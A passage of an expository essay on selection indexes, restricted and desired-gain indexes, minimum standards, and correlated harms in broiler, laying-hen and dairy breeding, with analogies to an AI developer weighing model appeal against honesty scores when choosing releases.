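where $r_P$ is the correlation between the scores. The advantage is 15 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and 100 per cent at −0.5. Against minimum standards at −0.5, it is 22 per cent for a breeder who keeps a tenth and 43 per cent for one who keeps half. The genetic correlation drops out of these formulas, but it matters when the traits differ in importance, and Young could find no general rule for its effect there.

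Selecting on one trait at a time is especially inefficient when the traits' true merits are negatively correlated. Suppose the developer picks one release for appeal and the next for honesty, at a selection intensity of 1 each time. The first release raises appeal by 0.89 and lowers honesty by 0.45. The second lowers appeal by 0.22 and raises honesty by 0.45. The total gain is 0.67, all of it in appeal, whereas two rounds of selection on the optimal index would have gained 1.10.

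These comparisons hold best for a single round of selection. Finney warned that selection distorts the normal distribution the formulas assume and reduces the variation in every trait correlated with the index. He expected the formulas to overestimate later gains, and the overestimate to grow quickly if breeders kept less than a tenth of the candidates in each generation.

### Holding a trait constant

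Young also gave an example from Merino sheep of why efficiency might not be enough. An index for fleece weight and crimp (the waves in the wool fibre), using the economic weights of the time, would have reduced crimp in every future generation. A breeder who could not accept that needed a different method. Young credits Morley with describing, in 1955, an index built to improve one trait while holding another constant.

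Kempthorne and Nordskog set out the theory of such restricted indexes in 1959. By the response formula already given, trait $j$ stays where it is, on average, if

$$\mathbf{b}'\mathbf{G}_j = 0.$$

The breeder therefore looks for the weights that minimise the average squared error of the index, as before, but only among those that meet this condition. The usual method is to add the condition to the error with a multiplier, $\mu$, and set the derivatives to zero. That gives

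$$\mathbf{P}\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{v} - \mu\,\mathbf{G}_j.$$

Now $\mathbf{G}_j$ is just one column of $\mathbf{G}$, so the right side equals $\mathbf{G}$ times a list of economic weights in which $v_j$ has become $v_j - \mu$. In other words, a restricted index is an ordinary index with a different economic weight on the restricted trait. Putting the solution for $\mathbf{b}$ back into the condition gives the size of the change:

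$$\mu = \frac{\mathbf{G}_j'\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{G}_j'\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G}_j}.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the ordinary index and the trait. If selection on the ordinary index already causes no expected change in the trait, $\mu$ is zero and the index stays the same.

For appeal and honesty, the numerator is −0.083 and the denominator is 0.333, so $\mu$ = −0.25. Holding honesty constant is therefore equivalent to giving honesty an economic weight of 1.25 against 1 for appeal, the same weight that left honesty unchanged earlier. The index weights become 0.375 on the appeal score and 0.1875 on the honesty score. The gain is 0.53, all of it in appeal, which is less than 4 per cent below the total gain from the optimal index.

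The guarantee depends on having the right covariances. If the developer builds this index for a correlation of −0.5 between the true merits, honesty falls by 0.15 per unit of selection intensity when the correlation is really −0.7 and rises by 0.13 when it is −0.3. Each further restriction also removes one direction in which the index could make improvements, and a breeder who restricts as many traits as she has scores has nothing left to select on.

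Requiring a trait to stay unchanged prevents it from improving as well as declining. With an honesty test of reliability 0.8, the optimal index raised appeal and honesty by 0.41 each. The restricted index, which holds honesty constant, would raise appeal by 0.73 and imply an economic weight of only 0.59 on honesty. A developer that imposed the restriction to protect honesty would be undervaluing it. Later indexes let the breeder require that a trait not fall while still allowing it to rise, which is closer to what most people want from such a rule.

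### Naming the gains instead of the weights

A breeder can go further and state how much she wants every trait to change. Pesek and Baker proposed this in 1969 for breeders who could not put prices on their traits. She writes a list of desired gains, $\mathbf{d}$, and looks for index weights that satisfy $\mathbf{G}'\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{d}$. If she has more scores than traits, many sets of weights will do, and she takes the one that gives the index the smallest variance:

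$$\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G}\,(\mathbf{G}'\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G})^{-1}\mathbf{d}.$$

The response is then $i\,\mathbf{d}/\sigma_I$. The breeder fixes the proportions among the gains, but the size of the gains depends on the variation in her animals and the intensity of selection.

The method is still in use. A 2023 manual from the plant-breeding platform Excellence in Breeding teaches it step by step, with optional software for adjusting the desired gains. In some versions, the breeder fixes the proportions for some traits and keeps economic weights for the rest. Itoh and Yamada proved in 1987 that three such indexes, one adapted from Kempthorne and Nordskog's, are equivalent. *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2019) extends this kind of constraint to breeding values estimated from DNA.

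If the developer in the example wanted equal gains in appeal and honesty, the formula would give an index that adds the two raw scores. This index implies an economic weight of 1.63 on honesty. A developer who values honesty that much loses nothing by using it, but one who values the traits equally gives up about a fifth of the optimal index's total gain.

van der Werf objects that desired gains can imply quite extreme economic weights. His figures for beef cattle imply that holding feed intake constant would be optimal only if a daily kilogram of feed cost about $9.20. At the $4 in his example the restriction reduces the gain from $5.55 to $4.76, or by 14 per cent. At his more realistic 50 cents, the loss is nearly 30 per cent. His advice is to work out the economic weight that would make a desired change optimal and then ask if anyone believes it.

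Gibson and Kennedy (1990), in *The use of constrained selection indexes in breeding for economic merit*, extended the objection to all constrained indexes by showing that each one has a set of implied economic weights, as the algebra above shows for a single restriction. If the true weights are known and each extra unit of a trait is worth the same, the ordinary index is optimal by definition, and a constrained one will usually be worse. Examples they took from the literature suggested that the loss could be severe. They argued that economic weights can always be estimated, that breeders can vary uncertain weights to see how much they matter, and that constrained indexes should be avoided for economic selection.

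This seems right for feed, which has a price, but it's harder to accept for honesty. A developer would struggle to say if honesty is worth 1 or 1.25 times as much as appeal, and in that range the restriction loses almost nothing, so it may well be sensible. But Gibson and Kennedy's main result still applies, because a developer that imposes a restriction to avoid setting a weight has set one anyway, and should at least calculate what it is.

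### What a floor lets through

A minimum standard applies to the measured score, which contains error. In the example, suppose the developer blocks any candidate whose honesty score is below average. With a reliability of 0.2, the error on one test has a standard deviation of 2. A candidate whose true honesty is one standard deviation below average needs an error of more than +1 to pass, which happens 31 per cent of the time. With a reliability of 0.8, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the same candidate passes 2 per cent of the time. A candidate one standard deviation above average wrongly fails at the same rates.

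Raising the floor lets through fewer poor candidates but rejects more good ones. With the noisy test, the developer would have to set the floor at +3 to let through only 2 per cent of those poor candidates, and a candidate one standard deviation above average would then pass only 16 per cent of the time. Retesting can make a floor much weaker. If staff may run the noisy test three times and count any pass, the poor candidate gets through 67 per cent of the time. Averaging sixteen independent runs reduces this to 2 per cent.

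The next table compares floors with indexes, using the noisy honesty test and assuming that the developer picks a candidate from the best tenth of a large pool. The last column gives the chance that the chosen candidate's true honesty is more than one standard deviation below average, which is 16 per cent for a candidate drawn at random.

| Rule | Appeal | Honesty | Total | Chance of very low honesty |
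|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal score alone | +1.57 | −0.78 | 0.78 | 41% |
| Floor at average honesty, then highest appeal scores | +1.05 | −0.19 | 0.86 | 18% |
| Floors on both scores, set to hold honesty constant | +0.82 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 12% |
| Restricted index | +0.93 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 16% |
| Optimal index | +1.23 | −0.27 | 0.96 | 23% |
| Appeal score plus 0.8 × honesty score | +0.55 | +0.28 | 0.83 | 10% |

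With a floor at average honesty, true honesty still falls by 0.19, although every chosen candidate has an above-average honesty score. The developer then picks the most appealing of those that passed, and their true honesty tends to be lower than their scores. With a reliability of 0.8, the same rule would raise honesty by 0.41.

The third row follows Young's suggestion that breeders can also hold a trait constant with minimum standards, by balancing selection on the two traits so that the changes cancel. Here that means taking candidates in the top 36 per cent on both tests. This does hold the trait constant, but it improves appeal less than the restricted index does.

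Under the restricted index, the chance of very low honesty is the same as for a random draw, because the condition $\mathbf{b}'\mathbf{G}_j = 0$ makes the index uninformative about honesty. This is acceptable for a breeder, because she selects many parents and the next generation inherits their average. But a developer ships only one model, which could have very low honesty even though the average change in honesty is zero.

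### When harm rises sharply

All the efficiency results assume that an extra unit of a trait is worth the same whatever the trait's level. Young says his comparisons cover only linear cases, and that the methods may rank quite differently in others. Finney describes a non-linear case, in which the breeder wants as much as possible of one trait and only a small probability that certain others fall below set limits. Minimum standards and tandem selection may then compare better with the index. Van der Werf also gives non-linear profit as a possible reason to use minimum standards.

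Suppose that honesty and appeal are equally valuable, but that a model whose honesty is below −1 causes serious harm, worth a loss of 5. Three candidates are available, and for now their true merits are known:

| Candidate | Appeal | Honesty | Simple sum | Value after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| B | +1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | +2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

C is the best choice, but the simple sum picks A. C ranks above A only if the weight on honesty is more than 1.43, and above B only if it is less than 1.25, so no weighted sum puts C first. A floor at −1 removes A, and the simple sum then picks C. The floor works because the harm begins at a particular level, which a constant weight per unit can't represent.

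This advantage shrinks when the test is noisy and the pool is large. In the larger table, adding 0.8 of the honesty score to the appeal score gives a slightly higher total than floors on both scores, and a lower chance of very low honesty. A heavier weight on honesty can replace the floor here because noisy scores don't reliably show which candidates are below it. This result fits Gibson and Kennedy's finding that a suitable linear index comes very close to the best economic response even when economic weights aren't constant. But they studied livestock populations, and a developer with three candidates may face exactly the choice between A, B and C.

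If the harm is severe, the developer could apply Finney's condition directly and ship only if the chance that true honesty is below −1 is at most 5 per cent. It would estimate honesty from both scores and require a margin above −1 for the remaining uncertainty. With the noisy test, the estimate would have to be at least +0.34, and 28 per cent of candidates would qualify. With a reliability of 0.8, it would have to be at least −0.28, and 62 per cent would qualify. Since 84 per cent of candidates are truly above the line, using the noisy test would mean rejecting many acceptable models.

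A floor also doesn't prevent decline above it. If the first model is two standard deviations above the floor, honesty could fall by 0.27 standard deviations at each of seven launches, the loss under the optimal index in the larger table, and still be above the floor. The developer could instead require each new model to score at least as well as the last. But with the noisy test, the difference between two single scores has an error of 2.8 standard deviations of true honesty, about ten times the loss this rule is meant to detect.

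## Controlled breeding experiments: broiler chickens and laying hens

The theory predicts that a trait with no weight in the index will change if it is correlated with the weighted traits. Farm records alone can't show whether this happened, because feed, housing and veterinary care changed along with the genes. If chickens die more often than they did in 1960, the cause could be selection, crowding or a new disease. Better feed could also hide a genetic decline.

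### What a control line is for

Breeders deal with this by keeping a control line, a population bred without selection. They mate the birds at random and use enough parents that chance doesn't change the genes much. Over any period, a commercial strain changes by $\Delta G + \Delta E$, the sum of its genetic and environmental changes, while the control changes by $\Delta E$ alone. Subtracting the control's change from the commercial strain's leaves $\Delta G$.

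This works only if the control has stayed the same and a change of environment affects both strains equally. The second condition often fails, but researchers can check it by raising both strains in both environments.

The usual control for broilers (chickens raised for meat) goes back to 1957, when researchers in Ottawa combined three commercial meat strains with an experimental one. The University of Georgia keeps a line descended from it, the Athens-Canadian Randombred Control, which more than 100 papers have used to represent the chickens of the 1950s. A developer could similarly keep an old model and run it on every new version of a test, since a change in its score would mean that the test had changed.

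### Two strains on two diets

Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi (2003), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers*, raised the Athens control and the Ross 308, a commercial strain of 2001, on diets typical of 1957 and 2001. The table gives the average weight at 42 days, with kilograms of feed per kilogram of bird in brackets.

| Strain | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
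| 1957 control | 539 g (2.34) | 578 g (2.14) |
| 2001 Ross 308 | 2,126 g (1.92) | 2,672 g (1.62) |

The new strain on the 2001 diet weighed 2,133 g more than the old strain on the 1957 diet. Changing only the strain adds 1,587 g on the 1957 diet and 2,094 g on the 2001 diet, so genes account for between 74 and 98 per cent of the increase, with a midpoint of 86. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, cite a similar figure of 85 to 90 per cent from an earlier trial.

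The range is wide because feed and genes interact. The 2001 diet added only 39 g to the control bird's weight but 546 g to the modern bird's. Much of the benefit of better feed therefore depended on having birds that could use it, so there is no single way to divide the gain between feed and genes.

The modern bird on modern feed reached 1,815 g in 32 days. The 1957 bird on 1957 feed would have needed 101 days and three times as much feed. Few birds of either strain died, but the 1957 strain's mortality was about half that of the modern strain.

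### A strain from the middle of the period

Researchers at the University of Alberta later added an intermediate date to the comparison. They raised 180 chicks from each of three strains on the same modern diet, in separate pens of the same kind. One strain had been unselected since 1957, another since 1978, and the third was the Ross 308 sold commercially in 2005. At 56 days the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kg respectively. From the 1957 strain to the 2005 strain, weight at 42 days rose by a compound 3.3 per cent a year. Because the strains were raised in the same conditions, the differences between them on this diet are genetic.

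The Alberta team also dissected birds twice a week, and the results suggest that traits follow the weights breeders give them. The main breast muscle made up no larger a share of the body in the 1978 strain than in the 1957 strain, but by 2005 its share was about 80 per cent higher than in 1957. Breast meat was becoming valuable in its own right during the period when the muscle grew. American producers sold 83 per cent of broilers as whole birds in 1962 but only 11 per cent in 2005, when the rest were sold as parts or processed products. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports a similar contrast. At five weeks of age, breast muscle was about 9 per cent of body mass in a line unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18 per cent in the modern Ross 708.

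Belly fat relative to body size rose between the 1957 and 1978 strains and had partly fallen back by 2005. Selection for body weight, with fat increasing as a correlated response, followed by selection against fat would produce this pattern. But these three strains aren't enough to determine the index weights that breeding companies used in the years between.

### Deaths, legs and hearts

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an earlier trial. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers* (Havenstein and colleagues, 1994) compared the same 1957 control with a commercial strain of 1991. Rauw and colleagues report the main results. By 42 days, 9.7 per cent of the commercial birds had died, against 2.2 per cent of the controls. Most of the later deaths in the commercial strain were sudden or involved leg problems or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that accompanies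 heart failure. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a defect in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5 per cent of the commercial birds and 1.2 per cent of the controls.

Mortality in the commercial strain was more than four times the control's in 1991 but only about twice the control's in 2001. Breeders may have repaired some of the damage, but the two trials may also have differed in other ways.

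Rauw and colleagues point out that the commercial strain does not descend from the control, so some of the gap may date from before 1957. Experiments that select lines for different traits are better evidence, and Rauw and colleagues describe one by Leenstra. She selected one line for high weight at six weeks and another for low feed conversion (less feed per kilogram of growth). Among males, 28 per cent of the heavy line had severe dyschondroplasia, against 3 per cent of the efficient line. Mortality was 7.4 per cent in the heavy line and 2.0 per cent in the efficient one. Both are production traits that a farmer would pay for, and the choice between them had a large effect on dyschondroplasia, which neither measures.

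Turkeys selected for weight were also more vulnerable to infection. In a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, 11.8 per cent of a heavy line died, against 1.6 per cent of a randombred control line. When researchers infected both lines with Newcastle disease virus, 32.5 per cent of the heavy line died, against 15.8 per cent of the control.

The link between fast growth and heart failure is plausible but less settled. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* describes muscles growing faster than the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen, and cites a comparison of two strains in which the one that gained more weight had more deaths from ascites. The disease was once a problem of high altitude, where oxygen is scarce, but since about 1980 farmers have seen it at sea level too. In the Alberta dissections, heart weight relative to body size was about the same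 in 2005 as in 1957, while the share of breast muscle had risen greatly, which fits a mismatch between muscle and heart. But *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a review, warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes the circulation to fail.

Some of the losses appeared in the parents of the meat birds, so a test of growing chickens would miss them. According to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, growth and reproduction are negatively correlated, and breeding companies manage this partly by selecting male lines mainly for growth and efficiency, and female lines for reproduction as well as growth. The parents still carry the genes for a large appetite, so farmers have to ration their feed. In one experiment that Rauw and colleagues cite, 15 generations of selection for weight lowered the hatch rate of fertile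 eggs by about 1.1 per cent per generation.

Turkey breeders went further, selecting for weight until males were so heavy that they injured the hens in mating. This would ordinarily have stopped the programme, but breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. Natural mating had set a minimum standard for breeding birds, and artificial insemination removed it.

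### Walking ability on commercial farms

Trials with control lines take place in research pens, but Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, measured lameness on farms. Trained vets visited 176 flocks, usually about three days before slaughter, at five companies that together raised over half of Britain's broilers. They scored the walking of about 51,000 birds from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). Of these birds, 27.6 per cent scored 3 or worse, a level at which studies with painkillers suggest that birds can be in pain, including 3.3 per cent that could hardly walk or could not stand. These figures are probably too low for the country as a whole, because only willing companies took part and all of them had a policy of culling badly lame birds.

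The flocks differed a great deal. At the first visit, one company had 8.5 per cent of its birds at 3 or above, while the other four had between 23 and 30 per cent. Knowles and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the average score of each flock, using about 150 facts on how the farmer had raised it. Birds came mostly from two breeding companies, and a flock made up entirely of breed A scored 0.24 better than one made up entirely of breed B, other things equal. The model's other estimates help to put that number in proportion. A farmer could get the same improvement by:

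- slaughtering five days earlier
- giving the birds three more hours of darkness a day
- raising the share of whole wheat in the feed by 14 percentage points
- cutting the stocking density by 18.5 kg of bird per square metre, which is more than half the average.

Farmers chose these practices for their own reasons, so the estimates are associations, and an unrecorded difference between farms could explain some of them. The breed estimate also doesn't measure how much fifty years of selection harmed the birds' legs, because it compares two modern, fast-growing breeds and the survey had no control line.

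Knowles and colleagues think that darkness, whole wheat and broken feed pellets helped birds walk better mainly because the birds ate or digested less and grew more slowly. Selection gave the birds the capacity to grow fast, and they tended to walk worse on farms whose practices brought out more of that capacity. This suggests the same interaction between genes and husbandry as in the two-diet trial. A farmer can improve leg health somewhat by slowing growth, but that gives up part of what the breeder selected for. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird bred to reach 2.2 kg at 56 days, instead of about 35, would need 27 per cent more feed energy.

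Newer evidence on whether fast growth is linked to poor legs is mixed. In Denmark, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* reports leg disorders in more than 10 per cent of the birds that died or that farmers put down, with no significant difference between types of production. That disagrees with earlier work, which found a link. But the study counted only dead birds, so it missed lame ones that survived to slaughter, and such birds make up most of the 27.6 per cent found lame in Britain.

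### Does a limited budget explain the losses?

Rauw and colleagues suggest why growth and health conflict. They build on a theory by Goddard and Beilharz, in which an animal divides limited resources among growing, moving, fighting infection and reproducing. Natural selection produces a compromise among these uses. Artificial selection for growth shifts that compromise and uses up the reserve that animals need for unexpected stress. Traits outside the breeding goal should decline first.

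The arithmetic shows how this could create a genetic correlation. Let $x$ be the resources an animal gives to growth, $y$ the resources it gives to everything else, and $T = x + y$ the total. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Var}(T) - \mathrm{Var}(x) - \mathrm{Var}(y)\right].$$

If every bird has the same total to divide between two uses, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ is zero and the correlation is −1. If some birds have a much larger total than others, the correlation can be positive. The conflict is weaker when a fixed total is divided among more uses. With six uses that vary equally, the average correlation between any two is −0.2. Unless somebody measures the total, the theory is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any correlation.

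The version in which a shortage of feed causes the conflict looks wrong, because birds that eat more would then have better legs, and on British farms they had worse legs. The limit would have to be inside the bird, perhaps in its gut, its blood supply or the time its bones have to mature. Rauw and colleagues describe some evidence for a limit in the gut, which is that heavy birds were already eating close to capacity. In the first three weeks of life, researchers could force-feed chicks from a light line 23 per cent more than they chose to eat, but chicks from a heavy line only 10 per cent more.

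Leenstra's lines raise another difficulty. Birds with low feed conversion turn more of their feed into growth, so they ought to have less left over for other needs, yet they had far fewer severe leg lesions and deaths than the birds selected for weight. (She might have found them worse than an unselected line, so this isn't decisive.)

Rauw and colleagues suggest measuring the reserve by residual feed intake, the feed an animal eats beyond what its maintenance and growth should require. The Alberta researchers calculated a residual feed intake of 14 kcal a day in the 1957 strain, −7 in the 1978 strain and −2 in the 2005 strain. The last two figures were statistically indistinguishable, and part of the 1957 figure was spilled feed. By this measure, the reserve did not shrink after 1978, although 42-day weight more than doubled.

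The remaining prediction, that traits outside the breeding goal decline first, has better support, but ordinary correlated response predicts much the same thing without assuming a limited resource budget. A heavier body on the same legs would also be enough to cause lameness. The budget theory adds something only if it can predict which unmeasured trait will decline next, and for now it can do this only roughly.

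### Selecting for sound legs as well as weight

Kapell, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, give the breeders' reply. Five of the six authors worked for Aviagen, the company that owns the lines and sells the Ross 308. From 1985 to 2010, weight at about five weeks rose by 34 to 39 g a year in all three lines they studied. Over the same period, the prevalence of long bone deformities such as bowed legs fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The prevalence of tibial dyschondroplasia, which the company began recording in 1990, fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points a year.

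The company's method combined a minimum standard with an index. Staff examined every candidate and discarded any bird with a deformed leg bone, crooked toes or dyschondroplasia, however well it had grown. They also estimated breeding values for milder defects, which identified families prone to leg trouble even when individual birds looked sound.

The genetic correlations between weight and the various defects were only moderately unfavourable, ranging from 0.09 to 0.37, and the heritability of long bone deformity was low, at 0.04 to 0.07. By the rule for correlated response, selection on weight alone would have raised the prevalence of long bone deformity by about 6, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three lines over 25 years of growth at the recorded rate. Instead the prevalence fell by 15 points or more.

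The same data suggest that the minimum standard alone would not have been enough. If every parent is free of a defect, its prevalence among their offspring should fall each generation by the heritability times the current prevalence. At the prevalences of 2007–2010, and with about four generations in three years, the drop would be 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points a year. Selection on weight would raise prevalence by 0.2 to 0.6 points a year, nearly cancelling the drop in two of the three lines. This agrees with Mercer and Hill's 1984 prediction about these same lines, that programmes selecting for weight would at best keep leg defects where they were. The minimum standard would have done more in the early years, when defects were more common, but the family records probably mattered as well.

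These calculations are only rough because they use recent estimates for a trait that is either present or absent. Other experiments also indicate that breeders can change leg defects by selecting on them directly. In one cited by Kapell and colleagues, researchers bred one line for dyschondroplasia and another against it. The prevalence ended at 98 per cent in the first line and 5 per cent in the second, compared with 30 per cent in a control line.

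The main weakness of the Aviagen record is that it has no control line, and its trends are not corrected for changes in environment. The company changed its feed, lighting, litter and scoring equipment along the way, so some of the improvement could be due to better husbandry. When it bought a more accurate X-ray device in 2007, the recorded rate of dyschondroplasia jumped. Kapell and colleagues point to a 2007 comparison, co-written by an Aviagen employee, of three modern lines with unselected controls from 1972. The modern birds were heavier, had generally better legs and did not differ significantly in mortality. Kapell and colleagues also cite Canadian slaughter records, in which condemnations for twisted legs fell from 4.8 to 0.2 per 10,000 birds between 1999 and 2007.

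The record is still hard to reconcile with 27.6 per cent of British birds walking badly. Part of the explanation may be that the company scored deformities, and a bird can walk poorly without having one. Aviagen has since treated walking itself as a trait. *Genetics of gait score in broilers*, by Kapell, Duggan and colleagues, describes a walking score as part of how leg health is assessed in poultry breeding goals. *Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) reports that removing birds with leg defects from breeding programmes has reduced leg problems, but that fast-growing broilers still have scores that indicate impaired walking. According to the same paper, a selection decision takes about four years to show up in commercial flocks, so a breeder who waits for complaints from farms will have made several more generations of decisions by then.

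Further gains in growth rate may also be worth less than they used to be. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that even at the apparent biological limit of growth, birds would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner and use 8 per cent less feed energy. If that is right, putting economic weight on growth will produce little more progress, and the case for moving selection towards health is stronger than it was in 1985.

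### When the test pen differs from the farm

Aviagen keeps its selection candidates on clean, well-run farms in southern Scotland, but their descendants live in whatever conditions customers provide. Hock burn, a skin lesion that birds get from sitting on wet litter, became so rare on the farms' good litter that staff had little variation to select on. From April 2010 the company added fewer fresh wood shavings, which made the litter damper so that staff could identify susceptible birds. Recorded hock burn rose as intended. A safety test that every candidate model passes has a similar problem, because it no longer helps the developer choose among them.

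Laying hens are a stronger example. A breeder can measure a hen's egg production most accurately by keeping her alone, but farms have often kept several hens to a cage, where they peck each other, sometimes to death. Many farmers trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage. *Importance of genetic progress and of selection experiments in poultry* (Maijala, 1984) summarised comparisons with randombred controls, which showed that egg yield had risen genetically by about 2 eggs per hen a year while survival had worsened or stayed the same.

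In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. He housed each father's daughters together in a cage and selected or rejected the family as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, with most of the drop occurring by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year.

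Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. The average hen survived 169 days in the second generation and 348 in the sixth, while the rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days. Longer survival alone would have raised the total to about 181 eggs, and the higher rate of laying alone to only about 115.

A small extension of the earlier theory explains why the group matters. Suppose that hen $i$ lives in a cage of $n$ hens, and write her record as

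$$X_i = d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j + e_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the effect of her genes on her own record, $s_j$ is the effect of cage mate $j$'s genes on her, and $e_i$ is everything else. If selection changes the average $d$ and $s$ of the whole flock, the average record changes by $\Delta d + (n-1)\Delta s$. The true merit of a hen for life in a shared cage is therefore $m = d + (n-1)s$.

A breeder who tests hens in single cages sees only $d + e$. One who tests unrelated hens in shared cages, but picks the best individuals, selects on a record whose covariance with true merit is

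$$\sigma_d^2 + (n-1)\,\sigma_{ds}.$$

This can be negative. In a cage of 12 hens, if $d$ and $s$ vary equally, the average record declines when the correlation between them is below −0.09. A hen who does well partly by harming her neighbours gets a good score, and her daughters then harm one another. Selecting on the cage average avoids this because that average is the mean of the hens' true merits plus error, so its covariance with true merit is always positive. Keeping relatives together increases this covariance, which is nearly four times as large for 12 half-sisters as for 12 unrelated hens.

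Later estimates for three lines of laying hens attributed about two-thirds of the heritable variation in survival to social interactions. A breeder who considers only how a hen's genes affect her own survival misses that part.

Muir kept his unselected control hens in one-bird cages, where 9.1 per cent died, about the same as the selected line in shared cages. The control is a good benchmark for how well hens survive without cage mates, but it doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages in the sixth generation, so better management over the years could account for some of the improvement. Two follow-up studies addressed this gap. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared the behaviour of selected, control and commercial hens, all with untrimmed beaks, in 1-hen and 12-hen cages. A companion paper on heat and cold (Hester,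 Muir and colleagues, 1996) tested the same three kinds of hen under stress, and describes the selected line as having already shown better survival and less feather loss in shared cages.

Popular accounts sometimes go beyond this. Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection* says Muir compared breeding from the best hen in each cage with breeding from the best cages. The 1996 experiment had one selected line and an unselected control, so its figures don't measure how much better group selection is than individual selection. The case against individual selection is based on the covariance above.

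A developer that evaluates single copies of a model and then deploys many copies to work together is like a breeder using single cages. No weighting of the single-copy scores would account for how the copies affect one another unless the scores were correlated with those effects.

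## Population records: dairy fertility and the revisions of Net Merit

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has issued an index for ranking dairy cattle since 1971 and has revised it every few years. Each revision lists the economic weights, which broiler companies rarely publish for their own indexes, so anyone can compare the weights with what happened to the traits they covered and the traits they left out.

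The first index, Predicted Difference Dollars, estimated a cow's gross income per lactation from her milk and fat. USDA published a version with protein in 1977 and one for cheese yield in 1984. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) reports that USDA indexes included only yield traits until 1994.

### How far fertility fell

Selection for yield worked. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that average annual yield rose 79 per cent, from 6,309 kg in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004. Over the same forty years, the time a cow took to conceive again after calving grew by about 30 days.

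The US measure of this is daughter pregnancy rate. It is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period, which is the length of a cow's reproductive cycle. VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, calculate it from days open, the number of days between a calving and the next pregnancy:

$$\text{pregnancy rate} = 0.25 \times (233 - \text{days open})$$

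A herd that averages 133 days open has a pregnancy rate of 25 per cent, and one that averages 154 days has a rate of about 20 per cent. Every four extra days lower the rate by one point, so 30 extra days lower it by 7.5 points.

VanRaden and colleagues estimated genetic correlations with days open from the first-lactation records of Holsteins born in 1992–1994. The correlations were 0.38 for milk, 0.33 for fat and 0.32 for protein, with a summary figure of 0.35. The correlation is unfavourable because more days open means a less fertile cow. The heritability of days open is only about 0.04.

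The rule for correlated response predicts how much fertility should fall as milk yield rises. VanRaden and Seykora (2003), in *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, list standard deviations of breeding value that convert to about 755 kg for milk and 2.8 points for pregnancy rate. With a correlation of −0.35, each 1,000 kg of genetic gain in milk should lower pregnancy rate by about 1.3 points, or add about five days open. During the 1990s the breeding value for milk rose by 1,092 kg, which implies a loss of 1.4 points. The actual genetic loss, according to VanRaden, was 1.0 point.

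The genetic share of the whole decline is less certain. VanRaden and colleagues found that the genetic trend across four decades explained only about 40 per cent of the rise in days open. The rest would come from changes on farms, such as larger herds or different breeding routines.

An experiment in Minnesota suggests a much larger share. Since 1964 the University of Minnesota has kept an unselected line of Holsteins alongside a line selected for milk, under the same management. Yield and pregnancy rate stayed the same in the unselected line. In the selected line, yield rose and fertility fell steadily, at about the same rates as the national averages. Ma and colleagues concluded that the fall could only be a correlated response to selection.

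That conclusion is too strong, because the two lines may respond differently to the same barn. A cow that gives 11,000 kg of milk produces far more body heat than one that gives 6,000 kg, and VanRaden and colleagues found that the effect of season on fertility had grown over time, perhaps because heat stress does more harm at higher production. If so, selection made cows more sensitive to conditions that the unselected line could tolerate, and there is no single way to divide the loss between genes and environment. The same problem arose with the two diets in the broiler trial.

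The estimate of 40 per cent depends on the heritability assumed in the statistical model. If that value is too low, the model will attribute too much of a trend to the environment. The correlated-response rule doesn't settle how much of the loss was genetic either, because it predicts 26 of the 30 days if the whole rise in milk since 1964 was genetic and 13 if half of it was. Both sources indicate that selection for yield lowered fertility, and the rule suggests that the genetic loss was at least large enough to matter to farmers.

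Ma and colleagues also compared DNA from the two lines. They identified 234 regions of the genome that selection had changed, and 125 of these contained or lay near genes with a known role in fertility. That count alone is weak evidence, because many genes have some documented link to fertility. Better evidence is that in the regions with fertility genes, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower pregnancy rate, and this negative correlation was larger than in the genome as a whole.

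Much of the harm that high yield does to fertility may be indirect. eXtension's *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility* attributes more of it to poor body condition than to yield itself. Poor condition lowers the chance of conception, increases embryo loss and leaves more cows not cycling. A cow in early lactation often gives more milk than her feed can support and draws on her body reserves. Good feeding can therefore offset part of the genetic loss in fertility, and may have made that loss harder to notice.

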